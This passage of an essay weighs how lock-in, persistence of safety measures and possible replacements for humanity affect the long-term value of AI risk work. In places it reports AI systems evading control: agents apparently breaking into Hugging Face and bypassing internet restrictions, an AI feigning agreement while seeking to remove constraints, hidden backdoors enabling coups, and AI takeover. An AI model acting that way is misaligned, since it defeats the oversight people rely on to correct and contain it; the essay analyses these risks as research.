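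Much of the other recent work concerns how somebody might gain power with AI rather than how long they could keep it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system can override every political and military authority. An engineer might do this by hiding a backdoor in the system. It also quotes a warning by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that one person might command millions of superintelligent AIs. But a ruler who took power through a backdoor could be overthrown by someone using another. Finnveden and colleagues similarly say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a hack that caused limited harm in a decentralised world might be disastrous in a centralised one.

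*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) studies AI systems that already help governments repress people. It finds that features such as centralised data and weak oversight enable authoritarianism in democracies as well as autocracies, even when the AI isn't particularly advanced. It describes this as a continuing risk that calls for governance, which is a much weaker claim than that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent.

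Lock-in could also happen without anyone seizing power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper about the world around 2049, describes institutions that keep responding to whatever is most urgent and emotional. Experts in long-term planning leave, and eventually rebuilding their expertise costs more than any rational institution would pay. According to the paper, human disempowerment then becomes irreversible. That claim seems too strong, because a disaster or a change of government can alter what people are willing to pay for.

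Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use equations and simulations to study how norms change in a population that often uses AI. They find that value lock-in is a prominent risk when the AI's values don't adapt as society changes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that people's beliefs might come to depend almost entirely on which persuasive AI systems they talk to. In both cases, the values would last until someone retrained the systems. Developers do this often, so the values may not last long unless the systems have also shaped what developers and their customers want.

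### Could anyone specify and preserve the right goals?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are hard to reproduce in AI partly because people may not know their own values well enough to pass them on. It adds that current systems acquire preferences from text and feedback but lack the bodily drives that make human values persist. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts nearly the opposite problem, that an AI capable of reasoning would come to value its own freedom, treat imposed rules as outside constraints, and look for ways to remove them while pretending to agree. The two accounts conflict, but if either is right, an AI could not be relied on to uphold somebody else's constitution.

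Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to store minds helps with the first problem, because the founders wouldn't have to write all their values down. The second depends on whether training can produce systems that have the aims their designers intended, rather than merely comply under threat. No experiment on today's AI could establish that a system would keep those aims for a million years. Repeated testing and resetting would reduce the danger, but comparing the copies would not reveal a hidden aim that they all shared.

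These difficulties make it harder to lock in a good outcome than a bad one. Justice and human flourishing are harder to specify than a dictator's goal of having statues of himself in every city. Anyone who locks in a crude or mistaken version of a good aim will also preserve its flaws.

A civilisation could store a value perfectly and still stop pursuing it by mistake. A commenter in the *AGI and lock in* discussion imagines a civilisation that aims only to maximise pleasure. One of its AIs finds a persuasive argument that a new technology would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The civilisation's AIs all accept the argument because they share a flaw in reasoning, and the civilisation adopts the technology, which actually produces something other than pleasure.

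One reply is that a civilisation could be unreasonably conservative, giving most AIs narrow jobs and letting none do anything like philosophy, though the person who suggests this calls it a bad idea. The original commenter doubts it would work, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions, and adds that what would be lost through lock-in matters more than whether lock-in is possible. If the only way to make a society stable wastes 99 percent of what it could achieve, a long future under that society is worth much less than one would calculate from its length alone.

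A civilisation could instead keep thinking and take precautions against error, such as having many different people and AIs review each argument. It might then converge on the same values as other thoughtful civilisations, whatever values each started with. In that case, the future could be both stable and good, but the founders' choice of values would have made little difference to it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such convergence is possible, and say that their claim would then apply only to institutions that refused to carry out some philosophical investigations.

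The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries and still change their values. Software doesn't age either, yet it consistently rots. He also sees good reason to doubt that an AI's values would be stored in a separate part of the system that learning doesn't change. Finnveden and colleagues designed their resets and supervision for systems without that separation. Still, Hanson's examples show that not ageing is only a small part of what stability requires.

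### Would rivals or successors overturn it?

Hanson's other main objection is that immortal agents can still compete with each other. The lock-in MacAskill fears requires one power to take over the world, and Hanson thinks the only scenario that comes close to explaining how that would happen is a very sudden takeoff, in which a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else combined. He has long doubted such scenarios. He also expects any earthly power to face competition from aliens in about a billion years, so "forever" is an exaggeration. A billion years would still be more than enough for most calculations that favour AI risk work.

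Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, and he considers lock-in one of the weakest points in that argument. In *Weak point in "Most important century"* (2021), he lists things that have kept societies changing, such as death, new generations, natural disasters, military competition and rulers' limited ability to monitor people. He thinks technology could eliminate all of these, but he considers military competition the most likely to survive, because technologically advanced governments could still attack one another.

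Competition might have a predictable and permanent result. Karnofsky suggests that the hardest-working and most aggressive beings could eventually fill the galaxy, whatever values people now prefer or try to establish. Rivals could also agree to a joint institution enforced by AI systems, or defence could become so much easier than attack that their borders stopped moving. MacAskill admits that earlier defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trench warfare, were temporary, but he expects that technology might one day stop producing new ways to attack.

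One country might also pull ahead without a war. *How to make the future better*, a companion essay to MacAskill's, points out that whoever first claimed the solar system's resources could gain about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. A brief technological lead could then become permanent. This makes dominance somewhat easier to imagine, but it assumes that other countries wouldn't anticipate it or would fail to stop it.

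### Would those in power choose to stay open to change?

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might want an institution that they themselves could never change. Most elected governments don't try to preserve their societies exactly as they are. Karnofsky replies that an open society could close itself in any generation, and that if it does so for even a few years, it may never reopen. If an open society had a 1 percent chance per century of closing permanently, about 37 percent of such societies would still be open after 10,000 years, and about 1 in 23,000 after 100,000 years.

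This is a good argument that lock-in will happen eventually if it's possible and nobody acts to prevent it, but a much weaker one that it will happen this century. If the chance of lock-in were 1 percent per century, the typical society would go about 7,000 years before lock-in, and people alive now would be unlikely to have much influence on the form it took.

MacAskill gives several reasons to expect an earlier date. An intelligence explosion would cause so much upheaval that governments would want surveillance and other controls to survive it. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would have more to gain from staying in power, and AI advisers could tell them how to do it. He also points out that people who care about their values have a moral reason to entrench them, since a fascist regime might otherwise take over later. These motives are plausible, and many rulers in the past acted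 on similar ones. But those rulers' opponents also had motives to resist them, and future opponents would have AI advisers too.

A society might have to lock in its openness to stay open permanently, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. In *What We Owe the Future*, he favours limits on how far any single country or ideology can dominate. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce those limits could become the source of lock-in, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in while neglecting the institutions that prevent empires and sustain a variety of cultures. If such institutions can work without a central enforcer, the risk Hanson describes is smaller.

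Some people think early commitments can be worth making. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) compares certain agreements to insurance, which people can only buy before they know whether their house will burn down. Two countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI might both gain by agreeing to share the benefits. Once one is clearly ahead, it has less reason to sign. Such a deal would bind people before they understood the situation well, which is what advocates of keeping options open want to avoid.

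The technical argument that lock-in is feasible makes its probability hard to dismiss as negligible, but does not establish how likely lock-in is this century.

### Whether present work affects what lasts

Lock-in adds to the value of AI risk work only if the work changes which state the world locks in. Let q be the chance of lock-in, and suppose the work raises the chance that the resulting state is a good one from a to b. If D is the difference in value between a good state and a bad one, the gain is

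q × (b − a) × D.

If the work does not change the chance of a good state (b = a), the gain is zero even when lock-in is certain. If the probability of lock-in (q) is 10 percent and the work raises the chance of a good state by one in a million, the gain is 10⁻⁷ × D.

That influence has to survive until lock-in happens. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution might turn out to have had such influence, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal principles into AI-enforced institutions. Their values would have had to last more than 250 years by then. A safety rule that a company adopts today may need to last only a decade or two, but it will make no difference if the people who settle the outcome ignore it.

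A later lock-in can also undo an earlier success. Suppose a treaty keeps dangerous AI under control for fifty years, and then a coup that would have happened with or without it installs a permanent regime that cancels the treaty. The coup ends the treaty's effect as a reform, so it is a nullifying event in Tarsney's sense. If the treaty also prevented extinction, people are still alive because of it, but the regime now determines how much their survival is worth.

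A future under a permanent dictatorship could have negative value. MacAskill thinks that someone who becomes world dictator is more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. Progress on alignment could help such a person, since a permanent dictatorship needs AI workers that reliably do what their owner wants. It also reduces the chance that AI systems take power for themselves, so its overall effect depends partly on who controls the systems afterwards.

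As a simple example, suppose an AI takeover would have a value of zero, a good lock-in 100 and a bad one −100. If preventing the takeover leads to the good lock-in 60 percent of the time and the bad one otherwise, prevention is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20,

a fifth of what it would be worth if the good result were certain. If the two chances were reversed, it would be worth −20. Making either state last ten times as long would multiply the gain and the loss by ten, without making the good state any more likely.

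## Whether AI safety work lowers risk for good or for one period

Most AI safety work aims to stop the systems of the next few years from causing a catastrophe. If later systems will be just as dangerous, success now lowers risk only until they arrive, and people will have to succeed again with each of them. But if the danger passes once the world has survived the arrival of very capable AI, the same work could protect everyone who lives afterwards. Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on how the work lowers risk.

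### Four ways to lower the risk

Some researchers develop techniques that make a particular generation of models safer. They might train a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon, or have a second system check the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for signs of deception. To lower risk permanently, such a technique would have to work on every later model, and every developer would have to keep using it. A new way of building models, or a model clever enough to evade the technique, could make it useless.

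Knowledge from safety research can outlast the models it came from. If researchers learned why training sometimes gives a system unintended aims, they could use that to build safer successors. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that today's proposals will still apply if the threat is far off. Safety methods for older AI systems that followed hand-written logical rules might be largely irrelevant to today's systems, which learn from data.

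Even knowledge that carries over may make only a temporary difference. Suppose a grant leads to a discovery that somebody else would have made five years later. People may use the discovery forever, but the grant lowers risk for only those five years. Some knowledge may also raise risk. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

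Laws, treaties and regulators can cover models that don't exist yet. Their effect is permanent only if governments keep enforcing them, keep them up to date, and leave no country where someone can build a dangerous system. A later government can repeal them or stop paying inspectors, and a new kind of AI may fall outside their definitions. Some laws have lasted a century, but no institution has come close to lasting a million years.

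Alternatively, most of the danger may come from a single transition, in which AI systems become more capable than people. If the systems that emerge are aligned, they might protect the world from then on. A safety technique that worked on only one generation of models would have a permanent effect if that generation went on to keep everyone safe. The effect would end if those systems later drifted from their aims, came under the control of someone who misused them, or met a threat they couldn't handle.

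Lowering AI risk permanently is the most plausible way for a few years of work to protect people for millions of years, so the largest estimates of the value of AI risk work tend to depend on it.

### Why aligned AI might end the danger

Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* sets out the argument in detail. Existential risk is high now, mostly because somebody may build misaligned AI. Aligned AI is by definition not a threat itself, and if it is very capable, it can also stop misaligned systems, deal with pandemics and other dangers, and help people settle space. Risk then falls to a very low level and stays there.

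Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a version of the argument for a time of perils in which a single entity governs civilisation and manages its risks. *High risk, low reward* omits this argument, so Thorstad's case against the time of perils is incomplete where it matters most for AI risk work.

Supporters of the argument don't need to be certain of it. One supporter whom Rethink Priorities quotes thinks civilisation is more than 50 percent likely to reach a state in which the risk of catastrophe is close to zero. A 50 percent chance of a very long future is worth half as much as a certainty of one, which is still an astronomical amount.

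Large estimates of the long-term value of AI safety work require later risk to fall greatly. If a failed transition to advanced AI means extinction, raising the chance of a safe one by one percentage point adds 100 centuries of expected value when later extinction risk is 0.01 percent per century, but only a fifth of a century when it is 5 percent.

By Rethink Priorities' account, the fall in risk requires that aligned AI

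- can deal with the other existential risks,
- can stop any misaligned AI that someone builds later,
- stays aligned through all its successive versions,
- never comes under the control of bad actors, and
- faces no unknown danger that strikes before anyone has a plan for it.

If each of these had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about a third. At 50 percent each, it would be about 3 percent. But they aren't independent, since an AI capable of stopping every misaligned rival would probably be good at preventing pandemics too. Multiplying the five probabilities therefore probably gives too low a figure.

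Some of the conditions are also less demanding than they look. Rethink Priorities doubts that AI could prevent supervolcanoes or gamma-ray bursts, for example, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand per century. At that rate, humanity would last a million years on average if AI removed every other danger.

Dangers from people are harder for AI to prevent. AI could make wars between great powers more likely by speeding up arms races. And if releasing an engineered plague remains easier than defending against one, AI can keep people safe only by stopping everyone who might try, which could take more surveillance than people would accept. Keeping an AI aligned may also require developers to limit its abilities, which would leave it less able to deal with other dangers.

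Nielsen thinks people worry too much about whether an AI will escape human control. He thinks the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would give its users power and make it easy for them to create other dangerous technologies. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is no protection if the owner wants to release a plague. This objection applies most strongly to work that makes systems obedient, and less to work on what they should refuse to do and who should have access to them.

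*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress will create, but that others will arrive before it does. No one knows how many dangerous inventions remain, and even a civilisation with aligned AI would have to survive its first encounter with each one.

### Succeeding with every system and every developer

Even if the first very capable systems are aligned, their developers will probably want to replace them with better ones. Suppose each new generation has a 99 percent chance of being safe. The chance that all generations so far have been safe is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, after 100 generations, and it keeps falling towards zero as more arrive.

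For safety to last, either the replacements must eventually stop or the chance of failure must fall quickly from one generation to the next. If the first generation has a 10 percent chance of failing, and each later one has half the chance of the one before, there is an 81 percent chance that none ever fails.

A fall like that is conceivable, because aligned systems could help to align their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves) can mitigate alignment failures. If they continue to improve as fast as the models they work on, safety research might keep pace. But finding an unnoticed failure is harder than mitigating a known one. A flaw that the automated researchers share with the models might also pass from one generation to the next.

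Several companies and countries are building advanced AI, and a failure by any one of them could cause a catastrophe. If ten developers each have an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding such a failure, the chance that they all avoid it is about 60 percent. Sharing the same safety methods raises the chance that they all succeed, but also the chance that they all fail in the same way.

This problem does not affect the argument if the first aligned system can restrain the others. Rethink Priorities asks how capable it would need to be, and what freedoms people would have to give up in return. A system powerful enough to stop every rival developer would have much of the dominance that lock-in requires. Whoever controlled it could also make other choices permanent.

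### How sudden the change might be

How many developers must succeed at alignment depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Bostrom argued that AI capable of improving itself would probably become vastly more intelligent than people within a few years, and perhaps within hours. On that timescale, one project could get far enough ahead to take control of the world, and if its system were aligned, no other developer would have to succeed.

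Thorstad considers such a leap improbable. One reason he gives is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of 18. Another reason is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up without limit and the rest can't, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.

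He also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and similar tasks. Growth that looks explosive often levels off. For example, a 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

When he wrote the paper, he could find no plausible measure of AI performance that was itself growing exponentially, and he invited believers in the leap to supply one. One candidate now is the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of about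 four months for the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a little over three years. Thorstad calculated that intelligence would need twenty years to grow that much, even if it doubled every two years. A model that can do tasks a thousand times longer isn't necessarily a thousand times more intelligent, but his scepticism about fast exponential growth looks weaker than it did in 2024.

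His explanation of what growth requires has held up better. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the four companies planned to invest 77 percent more than the year before, so progress has required rapidly increasing effort. There is also little sign yet that AI's contribution to its own development is making progress explode. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, although the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Over roughly the same period, the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities kept rising at about 14 points a year, as it has since late 2024. The effects of the research Claude led in August may only show up in later models.

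So far, no AI developer has pulled far ahead of the others. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place when the testing company Artificial Analysis updated its index in September 2026 (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). If this continues, a single misaligned system is less likely to take over the world before anyone can react, but a single aligned system is also less likely to become powerful enough to protect the world from the others.

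Thorstad adds that if the danger is distant, it may be better to leave it to later generations, who will be richer and know more about the AI they face. This is reasonable for a threat a century away, but at the pace of AI progress in 2026, the people with better information may be today's researchers a few years from now.

### What has lasted so far

Safety techniques have a short, mixed record. Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor. A developer could try to reverse this with different training, but the change shows that a safety method can lose some of its value even if no one decides to abandon it.

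Competition, as well as technical change, can undermine company pledges. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026, less than three years later. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy remained in place, with new requirements for safety plans and risk reports.

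Actual pauses have been shorter still. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

Less than a month later, an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI announced a broader pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A pause can have a lasting effect only through what developers learn or fix during it. The September incident was much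 less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it suggests that the summer's repairs were incomplete.

Governments usually can't drop a law as quickly as a company can rewrite its policy, but they can delay it. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The same legislation added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. In the United States, Illinois and New York have enacted AI laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*), so there is no evidence yet of how well it will work.

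Histories this short can't show that a measure is permanent. Even if a type of law lasted only four months on average, about one in twenty such laws would survive the first year (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). News coverage may also make safety measures look more fragile than they are, because it rarely reports that a company has kept a promise for another year.

The record contains even less evidence about whether aligned AI would end the danger. No AI has yet been capable enough to protect the world, so nobody has seen whether such a system stays aligned. The broken pledges and postponed duties are evidence of how people behave while several companies compete to build more powerful systems. People would still behave that way before a decisive transition, but perhaps not after it.

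### When a few years are enough

A measure that is certain to lapse eventually can still have a permanent effect if it holds through the period when the outcome is decided. Suppose a safety rule has a 20 percent chance of lapsing each year. If that period begins in three years and lasts for two, the rule has a 33 percent chance of holding until the end. If it begins in twenty years, the chance is less than 1 percent. People who expect very capable AI soon therefore have more reason to value fragile measures.

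This calculation assumes that the rule is equally likely to lapse in any year. In practice, the pressure to abandon it will probably be greatest during the decisive period, when a company or a country could lose its lead through a short delay. For example, a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, but Anthropic's new policy, unlike its old pledge, allows the company to continue in that situation. A pause that binds all the leading developers would reduce that pressure, but it would require an agreement that they could verify.

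Cheap safety measures should last longer than expensive ones. A developer in a race has little reason to remove a monitoring tool that costs almost nothing to run, unless the tool stops the developer from releasing a model.

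## What would follow if the catastrophe were not prevented

The value of preventing an AI catastrophe also depends on how long the bad alternative would have lasted, which Tarsney calls "complement persistence". Suppose that:

- if people prevent the catastrophe, civilisation lasts for 100 million years;
- if they don't, an equally good replacement arises after 5 million years and lasts until the same date.

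Prevention then gains 5 million years of civilisation, because a replacement would have existed for the other 95 million. If the replacement is only half as good, prevention also gains half the value of those 95 million years, for a total equivalent to 52.5 million years of the original civilisation.

In Tarsney's model, replacements are the positive nullifying events, so their rate is part of λ. His upper limit for that rate is one in a million years, which hardly matters if later disasters strike every 10,000 years. But if disasters strike only once in 100 million years, replacements at that rate make λ about a hundred times higher. On his settlement figures, the $1 million grant is then worth less than 50 million units instead of about 450 billion. The largest estimates therefore hold only if survivors would be extremely safe and nothing would have replaced them.

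In the model, preventing the catastrophe stops making a difference as soon as newcomers replace humanity. This is too simple if the newcomers have to start from one planet. Suppose they began spreading through space 5 million years later than humanity would have, at the same speed. 100 million years after humanity would have begun, the region they had settled would be about 14 percent smaller than humanity's would have been (1 − 0.95³).

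### Another species on Earth

A pandemic that killed every human could leave most other species alive, including other apes. Evolution sometimes repeats itself. A Big Think article that draws on an interview with Ord gives the example of sea turtles, which evolved adaptations for eating seagrass several times in different periods. But those were modest changes to existing turtles, whereas only one species is known to have built an advanced civilisation. That one case is poor evidence about the odds of a repeat, because anyone considering those odds must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was.

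*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that helps show how much is uncertain. The model divides the path from dead matter to advanced life into easy and hard steps, where a hard step would on average take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson and colleagues cite estimates of roughly three to nine hard steps in Earth's history, and say that Earth will support complex life for about another 1.1 billion years.

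If the last step, from something like an ape to a technological species, takes 20 million years on average, a replacement is almost certain, and λ rises by 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year. If it takes 50 billion years on average, the chance of a replacement is about 2 percent, and λ rises by 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per year. Tarsney's break-even rate for a civilisation that stays on Earth, 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, lies between these two increases.

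A new intelligent species would also have to survive. In *Futures sustainability*, Tonn (2007) compares the probability that humanity avoids extinction with the probability that a new intelligent species evolves and then survives. He argues that anyone who favours human extinction has to believe the second probability is higher.

Even a smaller chance that another species would replace humans and last lowers the value of preventing human extinction. Suppose a replacement would evolve 30 percent of the time, and either species would have a 50 percent chance of lasting. Preventing extinction would then raise the chance of a lasting civilisation from 15 percent to 50 percent, a gain of 35 percentage points. Without the possibility of replacement, the gain would be 50 points. If both species face the same dangers, a 30 percent chance of replacement reduces the gain by 30 percent, however severe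 those dangers are.

### Aliens

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the enormous number of places where intelligent life could arise and the lack of any sign of it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the apparent conflict comes from multiplying single best guesses. In the paper's example, a star has a civilisation only if nine conditions hold, each with a probability between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for all nine gives 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. But if each probability is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21 percent.

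Sandberg and colleagues then use ranges based on current science, and the range for how often life begins is by far the widest. Given that nobody has detected aliens, they put the chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way at 53 to 99.6 percent, and alone in the observable universe at 39 to 85 percent. The highest figures come from counting the absence of interstellar settlement as evidence. The range for the origin of life is partly a judgement call, but they get similar results when they make it much more favourable to life. They also conclude that the improbable step is probably in the past. If so, the absence of detected aliens is only very weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves, and gives little reason to raise the disaster part of λ.

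Aliens could still arrive later. Hanson and colleagues argue that humanity appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that expanding civilisations would explain this. Once such civilisations had filled the universe, no species could evolve in unoccupied space as humans did, so a species like ours had to appear before then. Hanson and colleagues estimate that humans could meet one of these civilisations in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Averaged over that wait, contact adds between 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year to λ, which is too little to matter unless disasters and new species on Earth are both extremely rare.

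The estimate assumes that humanity appeared at a typical time for a civilisation that goes on to expand, which is a lot to infer from one case. It also assumes that such civilisations visibly change the regions they occupy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky doesn't rule out machines that expand quietly, in which case aliens might be closer than they seem. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar possibility, and predict that the borders between civilisations would then form long arcs that astronomers could search for.

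### AI systems as the replacement

Unlike a pandemic, which leaves the planet vacant, an AI takeover may leave a civilisation of machines. If that civilisation kept its aims and its power by the methods described earlier, it could prevent any new species on Earth from developing technology. It could also expand into space and occupy regions that aliens would otherwise have reached. The λ for preventing such a takeover therefore includes few positive events, so the loss is more persistent than the loss from a pandemic. If the aliens would have used those regions well, the universe would also lose more than humanity's own future.

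Some AI catastrophes would be more like a pandemic. A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* thinks many of them would be quite compatible with alien civilisations. For example, an AI might kill everyone and then break down because nobody was left to maintain its computers.

The table shows the loss, in millions of years of human civilisation, if humanity would otherwise have flourished for 100 million years. It leaves out the harm to people alive at the time.

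| What follows the catastrophe | Value per year, compared with human civilisation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 100 |
| New species after 5 million years | Equal | 5 |
| New species after 5 million years | Half | 52.5 |
| Aliens after 200 million years | Any | 100 |
| AI civilisation at once | None | 100 |
| AI civilisation at once | Half | 50 |
| AI civilisation at once | Equal | 0 |
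| AI civilisation at once | As bad as human civilisation is good | 200 |

On these numbers, preventing a takeover by a worthless AI civilisation gains 20 times as much as preventing a pandemic after which an equally good species would replace humans. But if the AI civilisation would be more than 95 percent as good as a human one, preventing the pandemic gains more.

People disagree about how much value an AI civilisation would have. On one view, only welfare matters and machines have none because they aren't conscious, so a galaxy full of them is worth no more than an empty one. Someone who is unsure whether machines count morally might discount their interests by the probability that they do. If that probability is 30 percent, and their lives would be 80 percent as good as human ones if they do count, the AI civilisation has 24 percent of the expected value of a human civilisation of the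 same size. Tarsney mentions this approach for simulated minds, but is unsure whether people should treat doubts about moral status like ordinary doubts about facts.

Others see conscious AI systems as possible successors. If everyone's welfare counts equally, and the machines would be as numerous as people and live at least as well, there is no loss after the takeover itself. Someone who values human relationships and cultures for their own sake would still see a great loss. People who care most about preventing suffering might prefer unconscious machines to humans who took factory farming to other planets. But they would have the most to fear from an AI that created suffering minds because they were useful to it.

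Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, see reason for optimism about powerful agents in general, because such agents will probably care about things that humans value or feel neutral about and are very unlikely to want exactly what humans consider bad. However, they also think that most expected future harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents. A misaligned AI could easily be indifferent to welfare, so their optimism applies least to the kind of successor that AI risk work tries to prevent.

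### Whether values would converge

A replacement for humanity would be about as good if all sufficiently intelligent beings eventually came to share the same values and act on them. Extinction would then do little long-term harm beyond a delay, and even a misaligned AI might come to use its resources well.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that such convergence is unlikely even among humans. People today agree that health and wealth are valuable, but both are useful for almost any purpose. With much better technology, someone who wanted as much pleasure as possible would build a very different world from someone who wanted to satisfy people's preferences. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people with different values might ask them different questions or ignore the answers. Extreme wealth may not make people altruistic either. Billionaires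 give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return.

The main argument covers both the case where there are objective moral truths and the case where there are none. If there are, they may seem so strange that even people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which physical systems produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. Forethought assumes that most possible futures fall far short of the best one, so that small disagreements like these can lose most of the achievable value. Someone who thinks many different futures would be about equally good can accept the argument and worry much less about who replaces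 humanity.

If there are no objective moral truths, people judging by their own values have some reason to prefer human descendants, who would at least start with similar values. Aliens and AI systems might start with very different ones. If there are objective moral truths, an AI might understand them perfectly and still not be motivated to act on them.

But doubts about convergence also lower the value of a human future. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised this to between 5 and 10 percent because of the essay's arguments. If humans would achieve 8 percent of the best possible value and their replacement 4 percent, the replacement would still be half as good. Extinction would lose nearly all of the future's expected value only if the replacement did much worse than humans, not just badly.

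The essay argues that trade is more promising. People who want comfortable human lives could have the Milky Way, while those who want the greatest total welfare could have the other galaxies, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. This works only if some of those with resources hold good values. A new species might have many factions, some with good values, but a single AI that controlled everything would have nobody to trade with. That is another reason to expect a takeover to destroy more long-term value than a pandemic. But factions could also threaten to create things that others consider terrible, and on some moral views, carrying out even a few such threats would destroy most of the future's value.

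## How small the probabilities are for AI risk work

The chance that AI risk work makes a lasting difference depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how likely the work is to prevent it, and how likely the result is to persist. Surveys of researchers suggest that the chance of a catastrophe isn't tiny.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey in which AI researchers gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, collected these latest responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people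 who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10 percent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. At a Harvard event described in the same paper, the audience's median answer before the talks was around 50 percent, but people who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

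The AI Impacts survey also has selection problems. Nine out of ten people invited didn't reply, and leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less than they used to. The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Portfolio reports that the respondents' median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection and framing effects among the well-documented biases of such surveys.

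Other surveys cover smaller disasters. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, but the study counted any loss above $100 billion as catastrophic. Humanity could recover from either kind of disaster, so these forecasts can't be used as estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe.

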